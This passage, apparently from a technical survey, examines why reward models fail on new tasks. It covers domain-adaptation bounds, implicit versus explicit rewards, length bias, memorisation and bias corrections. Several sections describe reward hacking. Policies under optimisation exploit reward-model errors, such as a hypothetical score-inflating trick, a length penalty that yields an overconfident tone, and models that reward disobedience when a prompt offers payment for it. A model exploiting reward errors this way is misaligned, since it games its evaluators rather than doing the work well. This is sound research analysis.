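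The version trained on all subjects gained 6.5 points in the categories far from maths, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM in the same runs, but did 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM in maths. *ContextPRM* concludes that the model learned to follow the logic of an argument in any subject. However, one of the paper's examples suggests that at least part of the improvement may come from better use of factual knowledge, which would depend on what the underlying language model had already learned about a subject. In that example, a solution wrongly names biotin as the vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids. The new model gave that step a score of 0.01, while VersaPRM gave it 0.98. The false claim doesn't contradict anything earlier in the solution, so catching it required some knowledge of biochemistry.

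Training on more abstract problems has so far transferred weakly to maths. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a process model on artificial symbolic problems, where a program can verify every step, and tested it on the maths solutions in ProcessBench. The model's F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, rose from 4.1 out of 100 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. It still found few of the errors in real maths, even though its training labels had none of the noise that affects labels for law or biology.

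## Theory of when a learned ranking carries over

The transfer gaps measured so far range from about −7 to 24 points. The standard theoretical tool for predicting the gap on a new task comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009), which proved an upper limit on the error that a classifier trained on one domain can make on another. One of its examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user.

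### The domain adaptation bound

A reward model acts as a classifier when it orders pairs. The input is a prompt with two responses, and the model $h$ outputs which response scores higher. Its error is the share of pairs it orders wrongly, or one minus its pairwise accuracy. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ for its error on the source and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for its error on the target. The bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + D(S,T) + \lambda.$$

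The distance $D$ measures how differently the source and target pairs can make two models behave:

$$D(S,T) = \sup_{h,h'} \Big| \Pr_S[h \neq h'] - \Pr_T[h \neq h'] \Big|.$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ range over all the models that the training method could produce. If two models rank every pair of summaries the same way but disagree on 40% of the pairs of tutoring answers, the distance is at least 0.4. The summaries then provide no evidence about which model is right on tutoring. The definition uses only the models' outputs, so $D$ can be estimated without labels.

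The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest total error that any single model makes on the two tasks:

$$\lambda = \min_{h} \big[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\big].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model with the smallest total error. If $h$ is wrong about a target pair, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two models disagree. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most the target error of $h^*$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most $D$. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

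### What the terms mean for preference pairs

Prompt shift and response shift change which pairs the model ranks, so they increase the distance. Criterion shift increases the joint error $\lambda$. Suppose two tasks contain the same pairs, but the preferred response differs in a share $q$ of them. Any model is wrong about each of those pairs on exactly one of the two tasks, so $\lambda$ is at least $q$. If the preferred response differs in every pair, $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%.

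If the prompts reveal which task applies, a single model could in principle follow both standards, so the joint error would be close to zero. But the distance would be large, because a model that uses this information and one that ignores it can agree on every source pair and still disagree on target pairs.

Disagreement among labellers also increases the joint error $\lambda$, even without any shift. In Le and colleagues' experiments, the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and on Anthropic Helpful had errors of 20.7% and 27.4% on their own test sets. If those are about the lowest errors possible, $\lambda$ is at least their sum, 0.48. For the HelpSteer3 model tested on Anthropic Helpful, the source error and $\lambda$ add up to at least 0.69, so the bound cannot guarantee an accuracy above 31%. The actual accuracy was 61%.

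Ben-David and colleagues found their bound similarly loose in an experiment on Amazon reviews. They trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of one type of product, then tested them on clothing reviews. To estimate the distance, they trained another classifier to tell reviews of the two product types apart. Classifiers trained on more distant product types made more errors on clothing, so the estimate was useful for comparing sources. But for books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of random guessing.

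They also left out a term for the uncertainty from estimating the distance on a finite sample. With their 1,600 word features and about 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type, that term is about 9, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting it below 0.5 would take about 3.2 million reviews of each type.

The joint error $\lambda$ causes a different problem, because estimating it requires labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues note that with enough of those labels, one wouldn't need to transfer a classifier. They treated $\lambda$ as negligible for reviews, since words of praise mean much the same for any product. That assumption is harder to justify for preferences about summaries and tutoring answers.

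### An example with correctness and brevity

Here is an invented example in which everything can be calculated. Each response has a correctness value $c$, which is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a brevity value $b$, which is 2 if it is short and 0 if it is long. The larger number means that brevity stands out more clearly in the model's input. People always prefer the correct response. The reward is linear:

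$$r = w_c\,c + w_b\,b.$$

In the source data, every pair consists of a correct short response and a wrong long one, so the preferred response always leads by 1 in correctness $c$ and by 2 in brevity $b$. If both weights start at zero, each training step on the Bradley–Terry loss adds a positive multiple of $(1,2)$ to them, which keeps them in that ratio. Their overall scale doesn't affect the ranking, so the fitted reward can be written as $r = c + 2b$.

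| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model orders every source pair correctly, scoring the correct response 5 and the other 0. On a target where exactly one response in each pair is correct and exactly one is short, but the two features are independent, its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. In half the pairs the correct response is also the short one, and the model ranks it first. In the other half the correct response is long and scores 1, while the short, incorrect one scores 4. Accuracy falls to 20% if the correct response is the long one in 80% of pairs, and to 0% if it always is.

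The next table compares this reward with two others that also fit the source perfectly. In the second row, brevity is worth 1 instead of 2, so training gives both features the same weight. Ties count as half.

| Reward | Source | Features independent | Features in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity stands out more | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Both stand out equally | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Correctness only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

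The criterion never changes in this example, and the joint error is zero because a reward based only on correctness is right everywhere. The failure comes entirely from the distance, which is 0.5 for the independent target and 1 for the conflicting one. The fitted reward's errors are exactly as large as the bound allows. The correctness-only reward makes no errors, but its bound is the same because both models have zero source error. A team therefore can't use the bound to tell which of the two models it has.

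Adding source pairs in which a correct long response is preferred to a wrong short one would fix the problem. Any reward that fits both kinds of pair must give correctness more than twice the weight of brevity, and every such reward ranks all the target pairs correctly.

### Bounds written for reward models

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* adapts the bound to reward models:

$$\varepsilon_T(r) \le \varepsilon_S(r) + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1(S,T).$$

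The error here is the average probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the worse response. $K$ limits how fast the reward can change as the text changes, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance the source examples must move to match the target examples. The theorem has no joint-error term because the paper assumes that one true reward governs both tasks, which excludes criterion shift. The theorem is the basis for a training method that reduces the distance between the domains.

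The proof has a gap because it measures the distance between source and target using single responses rather than pairs. Suppose the source pairs the four responses from the example above as correct-short against wrong-short and correct-long against wrong-long. The reward $c + 2b$ orders both pairs correctly. The target instead pairs correct-short with wrong-long and correct-long with wrong-short. The distance between source and target is still zero when measured on single responses, but accuracy falls from 100% to 50% and the paper's error measure rises from 0.27 to 0.48. The argument works if the distance is measured on whole pairs, with the better response marked.

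The same paper includes an experiment much like the correctness and brevity example, in which a model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. In the fruit version, four items are fruits and one is not, so "anything but fruit" always gives the right answer. On lists of four snacks and one other item, that rule always fails if the odd item is a fruit and otherwise does no better than guessing. If the odd item comes equally often from each of the other four categories, the rule is right 15% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The fruit-trained model scored 9.1% on snacks but 64.9% on vegetables, and the average over all twenty combinations of source and target categories was 31.8%. In most cases, the models had evidently learned more than this kind of rule.

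*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* gives a bound that depends on the training pairs' coverage of the target. It also assumes a single true score. Its measure of coverage, called connectivity, asks how strongly two reward models that differ on the target must also differ on the training pairs. With connectivity $\kappa$ and true score difference $\Delta$, the bound for any $k > 0$ is

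$$\text{accuracy on the target} \;\ge\; \Pr_T\big(|\Delta| \ge k\big) - \frac{C}{k^2\,\kappa},$$

where $C$ shrinks as the number of training pairs grows. The first term is the share of target pairs with a clear winner, and the second is a penalty for poor coverage. In the correctness and brevity example, connectivity is zero. The source pairs never separate the two features, so the bound guarantees nothing however many pairs there are.

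The paper calculated these quantities for the four datasets in its UltraFeedback experiment, using the margins between the learned scores.

| Trained on | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin, but accuracy on it is higher than on the two safety-related datasets, which fits its high connectivity. PKU-SafeRLHF has a smaller margin and lower connectivity than HH-RLHF, yet accuracy on it is no lower. With two measures and only four datasets, many accuracy rankings would have seemed to fit reasonably well. In the paper's experiments on artificial data, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when connectivity was high.

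### Why implicit reward models can fail on new wording

None of these bounds depends on how a model computes its reward, although this can matter a great deal. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit reward models from direct preference optimisation with scalar ones, which they call explicit. They trained both kinds on one of three preference datasets and tested them on that dataset and five others. The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons in-domain and more than 90% out-of-domain. The implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

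Lin and colleagues also tested prompt shift and response shift separately. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had newer Llama models write the responses. The explicit model did better in both tests.

Razin and colleagues ruled out one proposed explanation, that an implicit model has a harder task because it can raise a response's reward only by becoming more likely to write that response. They proved that an implicit model can rank every correct answer above every wrong one while remaining almost unable to produce a correct answer. They then trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for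 the explicit model, but never generated a correct route.

Their own explanation concerns wording. An explicit model computes $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$, where $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation, a list of numbers that the language model computes from the whole text, and $u$ is a list of learned weights. If the hidden representations stay fixed, one training step on a pair $(x, y^+, y^-)$ changes the reward of any other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

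$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is larger the more the model got the pair wrong. A response gains if its representation is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. It needn't share any words with either.

An implicit model depends on the words themselves. Suppose, in an invented case, that every response is a single token, and training teaches the model to prefer "Yes" to "No". The language model stores a vector $U_y$ for each token $y$, and the difference in reward between two tokens works out as

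$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \beta\,\big\langle (U_y - U_y^0) - (U_{y'} - U_{y'}^0),\; h_x \big\rangle,$$

where $U^0$ marks the values before training. Training on "Yes" and "No" moves only the vectors for those two tokens. For "Sure" and "Never", both brackets are zero, so the two rewards stay tied.

Razin and colleagues prove this for any set of single-token responses if the hidden representations are fixed, both kinds of model can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small enough. On pairs of tokens absent from training, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% throughout training. Let $u^*$ be the shortest weight vector that scores every chosen training response at least 1 higher than the rejected one. The explicit model eventually orders correctly every pair that $u^*$ orders correctly.

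The explicit model therefore succeeds only if, in its hidden representations, "Sure" differs from "Never" in roughly the same direction as "Yes" differs from "No". A change of task can break this condition. In the correctness and brevity example, $u^*$ is proportional to $(1,2)$, the same flawed reward as before, so the theorem gives no guarantee on the conflicting target. Checking how many new pairs $u^*$ gets right also requires labels showing which responses people prefer, and those labels could be used to measure the reward model's accuracy directly. No theorem described here predicts how accurate a given reward model will be on a given new task.

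### Experiments on new wording and new tasks

Razin and colleagues first tested the theory on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, trained models to prefer agreement, and tested the models on paraphrases of the responses. The explicit models ranked 100% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly. The condition on hidden representations held for all the paraphrases in the instruction-tuned models and for about 97% in the others.

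The implicit models did far worse than the theorem's 50%, but the theorem covers only single-token responses. In longer responses, a paraphrase may use a different token from the original where either would be about equally likely. At those positions, a training step tends to move the paraphrase's reward in the opposite direction from the original's. Training can therefore raise the reward of a chosen response while lowering the reward of its paraphrase.

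The second set of experiments updated all the weights of six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The training data was either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect maths solutions.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
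| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better when only the wording changed, as the theory predicts. The largest difference is between the two sets of maths pairs, where the implicit models' score dropped from 97.2% to 51.5%.

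The explicit models lost their advantage when the task changed. Those trained on UltraFeedback were 9.9 points behind the implicit models on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues did not establish why. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lin and colleagues' results, because their tests covered chat, instruction following and summarisation but not code or reasoning.

Both kinds of model told right from wrong maths solutions almost perfectly on RewardMATH, but were close to chance at ranking chat and code responses. The maths-trained process model of Chen and colleagues did help to select programs, but it was much larger and was trained on step labels, so the two results don't show which of these differences matters.

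## Experiments that look for the cause of the accuracy drop

When a reward model does worse on a new task, the prompts, the responses and the labelling standard have usually all changed together, so an experiment has to change one thing and hold the rest fixed to isolate a cause. Researchers have done this fairly well for unfamiliar responses. They have come close for misleading length cues and a reversed labelling standard, using deliberately extreme tests. The evidence on memorised dataset features is so far only correlational. Le and colleagues suspect that drift in the model's internal representations contributes to failures on new tasks, but say they haven't shown it to be the only cause.

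### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, changed prompts and responses separately. They used a small released reward model trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons, and machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They kept the original preference labels, so the criterion stayed the same, assuming that the better summary is still better in translation.

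The table also gives the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Confidence here is the Bradley–Terry probability that the model assigns to the response it ranks higher.

| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
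| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and translating the posts lowered it by 2.0. Translating both lowered it by 7.9 points, close to the sum of the separate drops, so the two shifts seem to reduce accuracy more or less independently.

LeVine and colleagues also scrambled posts by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random, and even completely random posts reduced accuracy less than they expected. A model that can still rank summaries when the post is random words must be judging the summaries largely on their own, so the small effect of translated posts doesn't show that it copes well with new prompts. Judging summaries this way does little harm when the task is still summarisation, but it would be a serious weakness on a task where the better response depends on the prompt.

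How much a reward model uses the prompt depends partly on its training pairs. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of CodeScaler with and without pairs in which the rejected program solves a different problem. Without these pairs, the model scored a program for the right problem above one for a different problem about 91% of the time. When they added such pairs for 30% of the data, the figure rose to 99%.

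When the summaries were scrambled slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. As the scrambling increased, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on clean text. Slightly unfamiliar responses are therefore more dangerous than very unfamiliar ones, because the errors are harder to detect from the score differences.

LeVine and colleagues tried to use the overall level of the two scores as a warning sign instead. Their detector rated a pair with translated summaries as more suspicious than an ordinary pair about 73% of the time. When only the post was translated, it did so 63% of the time. It's a little surprising that this works at all, since the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores.

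This experiment separates prompt shift from response shift more cleanly than the other studies here, but it covers only one model, one task and one unusual kind of shift. Users rarely pair an English post with a French summary, and translation errors may have obscured real differences between the summaries.

### Text that the language model finds probable

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, assembled 69 combinations of source and target datasets. In some, called extreme shifts, the two tasks have little in common. In others, called probing shifts, the target contains pairs designed to expose a specific wrong lesson that a model might have learned from the source. They tested reward models built on LLaMA language models with up to 30 billion parameters.

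Transfer was strong across many extreme shifts. After training only on Python problems, LLaMA-30B ranked answers to US history questions correctly 84% of the time. That was 87% of the accuracy it could reach with training on history, which implies a gap of about 13 percentage points.

On the probing shifts, after training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, the model gave higher scores to disobedient responses if the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. It also favoured answers that repeat common human misconceptions. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, not on the probing ones.

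LLaMA-30B could usually learn to make the right distinction, but training on the source hadn't taught it to, so lack of ability doesn't explain these failures. With training on the target, accuracy was close to 100% for most of the datasets, and this accuracy had almost no correlation with how well a model transferred.

Clymer and colleagues then compared the reward models with a rule that needs no preference data: pick the response to which the original language model assigns a higher probability. Across the shifts, the rule's accuracy on a target correlated with the reward model's accuracy at 0.7. LLaMA-30B's choices matched the rule's on 70% of the target pairs, but matched the correct labels on only 66%.

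A preference for probable text goes along with transfer failures, but nobody has shown that it causes them. Reward models may learn to prefer the more probable response because this rule works on the source, where it picked the right response in 78% of pairs for the extreme shifts. If so, the models trained on sources where the rule works best should share the most errors with it, but Clymer and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.2. They suggest that training may instead pick up features that are common in ordinary text, such as an agreeable tone, but say their evidence for this is weak. A better test of whether the preference causes the failures would be to train reward models on pairs in which the more probable response is the worse one half the time.

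For their benchmark, Clymer and colleagues selected 15 difficult shifts, some extreme and some probing. The best of seven training methods scored close to chance or below on six of the shifts. This is not an estimate of the failure rate for a typical change of task, because they chose shifts on which standard training had already transferred badly.

### Length

One of those 15 shifts comes close to a controlled test of length. The preferred response to an everyday instruction is always the shorter one in the source data and always the longer one in the target data. This repeats the earlier example of correctness and brevity with real text, and standard training again transferred badly. Length can therefore cause a transfer failure when it perfectly predicts the preferred response in the source data, though it is a much weaker predictor in ordinary preference data.

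The effect of length on the scores of ordinary reward models is harder to measure. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses doesn't isolate it, because long responses may also be more thorough. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite each response to change only one attribute. But GPT-4o also corrected typos and tidied the text, which raised the scores for reasons unrelated to the attribute.

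Their solution was to rewrite twice. Let $S(y)$ be a shortened version of a long response $y$, and let $L(S(y))$ be that version lengthened again. The estimated effect of length on this response is

$$r\big(x, L(S(y))\big) - r\big(x, S(y)\big).$$

The double rewrite compares two texts that have both been through GPT-4o, so the effects of the tidying should cancel on average. To check the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that begin with a vowel. A review's first letter shouldn't affect a reward model's score. The raw comparison and the single rewrite both showed a false penalty for starting with a vowel, which grew with the number of typos, while the double rewrite showed an effect near zero.

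They then applied the method to several leading reward models of the time and found a much smaller effect of length than the raw comparison suggested. They concluded that length bias may be mostly an artefact of careless measurement. That probably goes too far, because the method assumes that lengthening a text and shortening it cause the same unwanted changes. This is doubtful, since one adds material and the other removes it. They also didn't test whether length explains errors on an unfamiliar task. Still, their results are a good reason to distrust a simple correlation between length and score.

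The error analysis of CodeScaler has this weakness. Zhu and colleagues took groups of eight programs that a language model had written for the same problem, and found 347 groups in which the reward model ranked a wrong program first. These wrong programs were 28% longer than the correct programs ranked first in other groups, and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. In another 166 groups, the program ranked last was correct. These correct programs were about half as long as the wrong programs ranked last in other groups. In one case, a correct solution of 278 characters scored 3.97 and a wrong one of 661 characters scored 7.53.

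Zhu and colleagues conclude that CodeScaler partly uses length and keywords as signs of quality. They may well be right, but their averages compare programs written for different problems. Hard problems tend to need longer programs and also lead to more wrong ones. The wrong programs ranked top could therefore be longer than the correct ones even if length had no effect on the reward model's scores. Comparing programs written for the same problem would avoid this, as would adding code that does nothing to a program and scoring it again. The problems also come from CodeScaler's own training collection, so these errors are in-domain and don't provide evidence about transfer.

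### What reward models memorise

A reward model could also do well on its source by memorising features that are peculiar to the dataset. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, provide the most detailed evidence on this. They used two collections of conversations in which people judged responses to their own prompts:

- PRISM has about 1,400 people from 38 countries, who rated responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. It yields 57,900 pairs.
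- Community Alignment has people choose the best of four responses, all written by the same Llama model. The part used here has about 770 people from India and the United States and yields 137,000 pairs.

For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model 25 times, each time leaving out a different set of people. The starting point was Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with one billion parameters. Every pair was in the training data for 20 of the runs and held out of the other five. Write $p_i$ for the probability that a trained model gives to the correct order of pair $i$. The memorisation score of the pair is the difference between two averages:

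$$M_i = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_i \mid i \text{ in training}\big]}_{\text{20 runs}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_i \mid i \text{ held out}\big]}_{\text{5 runs}}.$$

Suppose a pair's average probability is 0.95 when it is in the training data and 0.60 when it isn't. Its memorisation score is 0.35, although the model would usually order it correctly either way. Another pair might average 0.90 and 0.20, for a score of 0.70. The model has learned the answer to that pair but no rule that would produce it. In both datasets, most pairs had high probabilities whether or not they were in the training data, and strongly memorised pairs were rare.

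To find out what the memorised pairs have in common, Verhoeven and colleagues used language models to describe every response by 84 features, including complexity, politeness, emotion and whether it complied with the request. They added the datasets' information about users and models, and trained a small neural network to predict the two averages and the memorisation score from the differences between the preferred and rejected responses. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions and reported three patterns.

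Reward models memorise pairs in which people strongly preferred one response. On PRISM, the probability that the model assigned to the preferred response rose steadily with the gap between the two ratings for pairs in the training data, but hardly changed for held-out pairs except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a good model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise only the difficult ones.

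This pattern is less worrying than it seems. The training objective on PRISM used the rating gap, so it may have directly encouraged the model to separate these pairs more widely. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears on Community Alignment, where the objective had no information about the rating gap. The memorisation score is also based on probabilities, so raising a correctly ordered pair's probability from 0.70 to 0.99 counts as memorisation even though it doesn't affect accuracy.

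**Features of the dataset.** On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models were not given the language models' names, but could apparently recognise their styles. They scored some language models' responses consistently higher than others, and did badly on held-out pairs in which people had preferred the response from a usually low-scoring model. Accuracy on such pairs fell much less when they were in the training data, which suggests that the reward models learned them as exceptions.

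A preference for responses written by certain models would be useless on a task where different models write the responses. However, people also tended to prefer the models that the reward models favoured, so some of what looks like recognition of a style may be recognition of better answers.

On Community Alignment, where one model wrote everything, the corresponding feature was the users' education. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with no more than secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or topics. They attribute the result to how the dataset was collected. But the group may have had different preferences, which would make this a small criterion shift within a single dataset.

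On unfamiliar pairs, the reward models apply simple rules too widely, such as favouring the longer or more complex response, or the one that complies with the request. They do well on held-out pairs that fit these rules and poorly on pairs that break them. During training, they memorise the exceptions, such as a justified refusal or a short answer that people preferred to a long one. A separate analysis used an algorithm to find the features instead of specifying them in advance. It gave similar results on PRISM, where the most strongly memorised pairs had very brief preferred responses, sometimes a single word. On Community Alignment, the algorithm found little that distinguished memorised pairs from the rest.

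This third pattern is a plausible explanation for transfer failures. A reward model can score well on the task it was trained for because it has learned a few crude rules and memorised many exceptions. On a new task the exceptions no longer help, so the model has only the crude rules to rely on. This would also explain why a model can transfer well to one dataset and badly to another, since the rules may be right more often on some datasets than on others.

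But Verhoeven and colleagues did not test their models on a different dataset. Their held-out pairs come from other people in the same collection, so applying their findings to unfamiliar tasks is an extrapolation. They describe the findings as associations, not causal estimates. A natural next step would be to train a model on PRISM, test it on Community Alignment, and see whether the errors fall mainly on pairs where length and compliance predict the wrong response. One could also train only on PRISM pairs whose two responses share a writer, which removes the writer as a cue, and check whether transfer improves.

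The training setup may also exaggerate the problem. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes over the data to bring out memorisation, but performance on validation data was best after one pass, and most teams would stop there. A model with three billion parameters gave similar results to the smaller one, but reward models in current use are often larger than both.

### Labels that follow a different standard

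To isolate criterion shift, an experiment has to keep the prompts and responses the same and change only the standard used to label them. Ouyang and colleagues' test on a fifth group of labellers came close, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. But the labellers all worked on the same project, so their standards were probably similar.

GENIES includes a much harsher test, in which the prompts explicitly ask for wrong answers to science questions, so a correct answer is the worse response. Clymer and colleagues' reward models still tended to score the accurate answers higher. A reward model can therefore fail on a familiar kind of question when the standard is reversed. This case is artificial, though, because few real tasks so directly reward what another task penalises.

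Nobody has measured how much of the transfer gap between realistic pairs of datasets, such as those of Le and colleagues, comes from differing label standards. A fairly simple experiment would be to have annotators relabel a sample of the target dataset's response pairs according to the source dataset's instructions. If the source-trained model were much more accurate on the new labels than on the original ones, the difference would be due to the label standard, because the prompts and responses hadn't changed.

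### What happens when developers remove a cue

If a cue such as length causes errors, removing its effect on the score should reduce them. Several attempts show that such a correction can fail to transfer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimated the part of a reward model's score that depends on length and subtracted it. When it applied such a correction to unfamiliar data from RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for one model and did not change significantly for a second.

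Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a related problem in another published correction. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. That figure pools responses to different prompts, whereas a reward model is used to compare responses to the same prompt. Within single prompts, four of the five models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five favoured longer responses after the correction.

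Lamparth and colleagues also showed that removing one bias can produce another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The next table compares training without the penalty to training with the largest penalty, with results averaged over four runs each.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
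| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The responses got shorter as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate, though its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their explanation, a policy that can no longer raise its score with longer answers exploits another feature that the reward model overvalues, in this case a confident tone.

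The comparison shows that the length penalty lowered accuracy, because training without it left confidence and accuracy unchanged. It is weaker evidence for the explanation of why this happened. A shorter answer has less room for reasoning and expressions of doubt, so the penalty might have the same effects without any influence from the reward model. Training with the penalty and a constant reward would test this.

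Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of response pairs can reliably detect the problem. With reward $r$ and starting policy $\pi_0$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The result depends on the starting policy $\pi_0$ as well as on the reward, but a fixed test set contains no information about $\pi_0$. The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the starting policy. The correction, the test pairs and the true quality of every response are the same, so any test score is identical in all four. In the first case the correction works, in the second it works but changes a second bias, in the third it shifts the bias without improving quality, and in the fourth it makes the responses worse without shifting anything.

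This limits what can be learned from pairwise accuracy about a corrected reward model, even if the test pairs come from the target task. Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing policies trained before and after the correction, and measuring at least length, confidence and agreement with the user alongside quality. They surveyed 30 published studies of bias correction, and none reported enough of this to show that a bias had disappeared rather than just moved.

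## Results when a transferred reward model selects or trains outputs

Most of the experiments so far tested reward models on fixed pairs of responses. A reward model that is accurate on such pairs may still give poor results when its scores are used to choose an answer or train a policy, because both favour high-scoring responses, including those the model overrates.

### How optimisation finds a reward model's errors

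Suppose, in an invented case, that one response in a thousand contains a trick that makes it worthless but adds 10 points to its score, while all other responses score about the same. Only 0.2% of randomly drawn test pairs would contain the trick, so it could hardly affect pairwise accuracy. Best-of-N picks a response with the trick whenever at least one of the $N$ samples contains it, which happens with probability

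$$1 - 0.999^N.$$

That is 1.6% for best-of-16 and 63% for best-of-1,000.

Reinforcement learning can search much harder. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to sum to one, so the share of responses with the trick becomes

$$\frac{0.001\,e^{10/\beta}}{0.001\,e^{10/\beta} + 0.999}.$$

The share rises from 0.7% with a strong drift penalty ($\beta = 5$) to 13% with $\beta = 2$ and 96% with $\beta = 1$.

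Random errors do less damage. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model ranks only 75% of pairs correctly, but the response it scores highest out of 16 has an average quality of 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a perfect scorer. That is about 71% of the possible improvement, and drawing more samples raises quality further. The result of optimisation therefore depends on whether errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring responses, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

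Training against a reward model can make outputs worse, as Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020. They trained several summarisation policies against one reward model, with different penalties for drifting from the starting model, and had people compare the results with human-written reference summaries. As the penalty shrank, the summaries first got better and then got worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. This overoptimisation happened on the same kind of Reddit posts that the reward model had trained on. On a new task, overrated responses may be more common, and a team without labels for the task will find them harder to notice.

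### Training a policy to write code

CodeScaler provides the most direct evidence on training with a transferred reward model. Zhu and colleagues trained two language models on the same 24,000 programming problems, changing only the source of the reward. The source was either one of three reward models or the problems' unit tests, which give a reward only if a program passes every test. The table shows the percentage of correct programs, averaged over four code benchmarks.

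| Source of reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Unit tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| Skywork-V2 8B (general) | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM-7B (code) | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler-8B (general, then code) | 38.56 | 43.35 |

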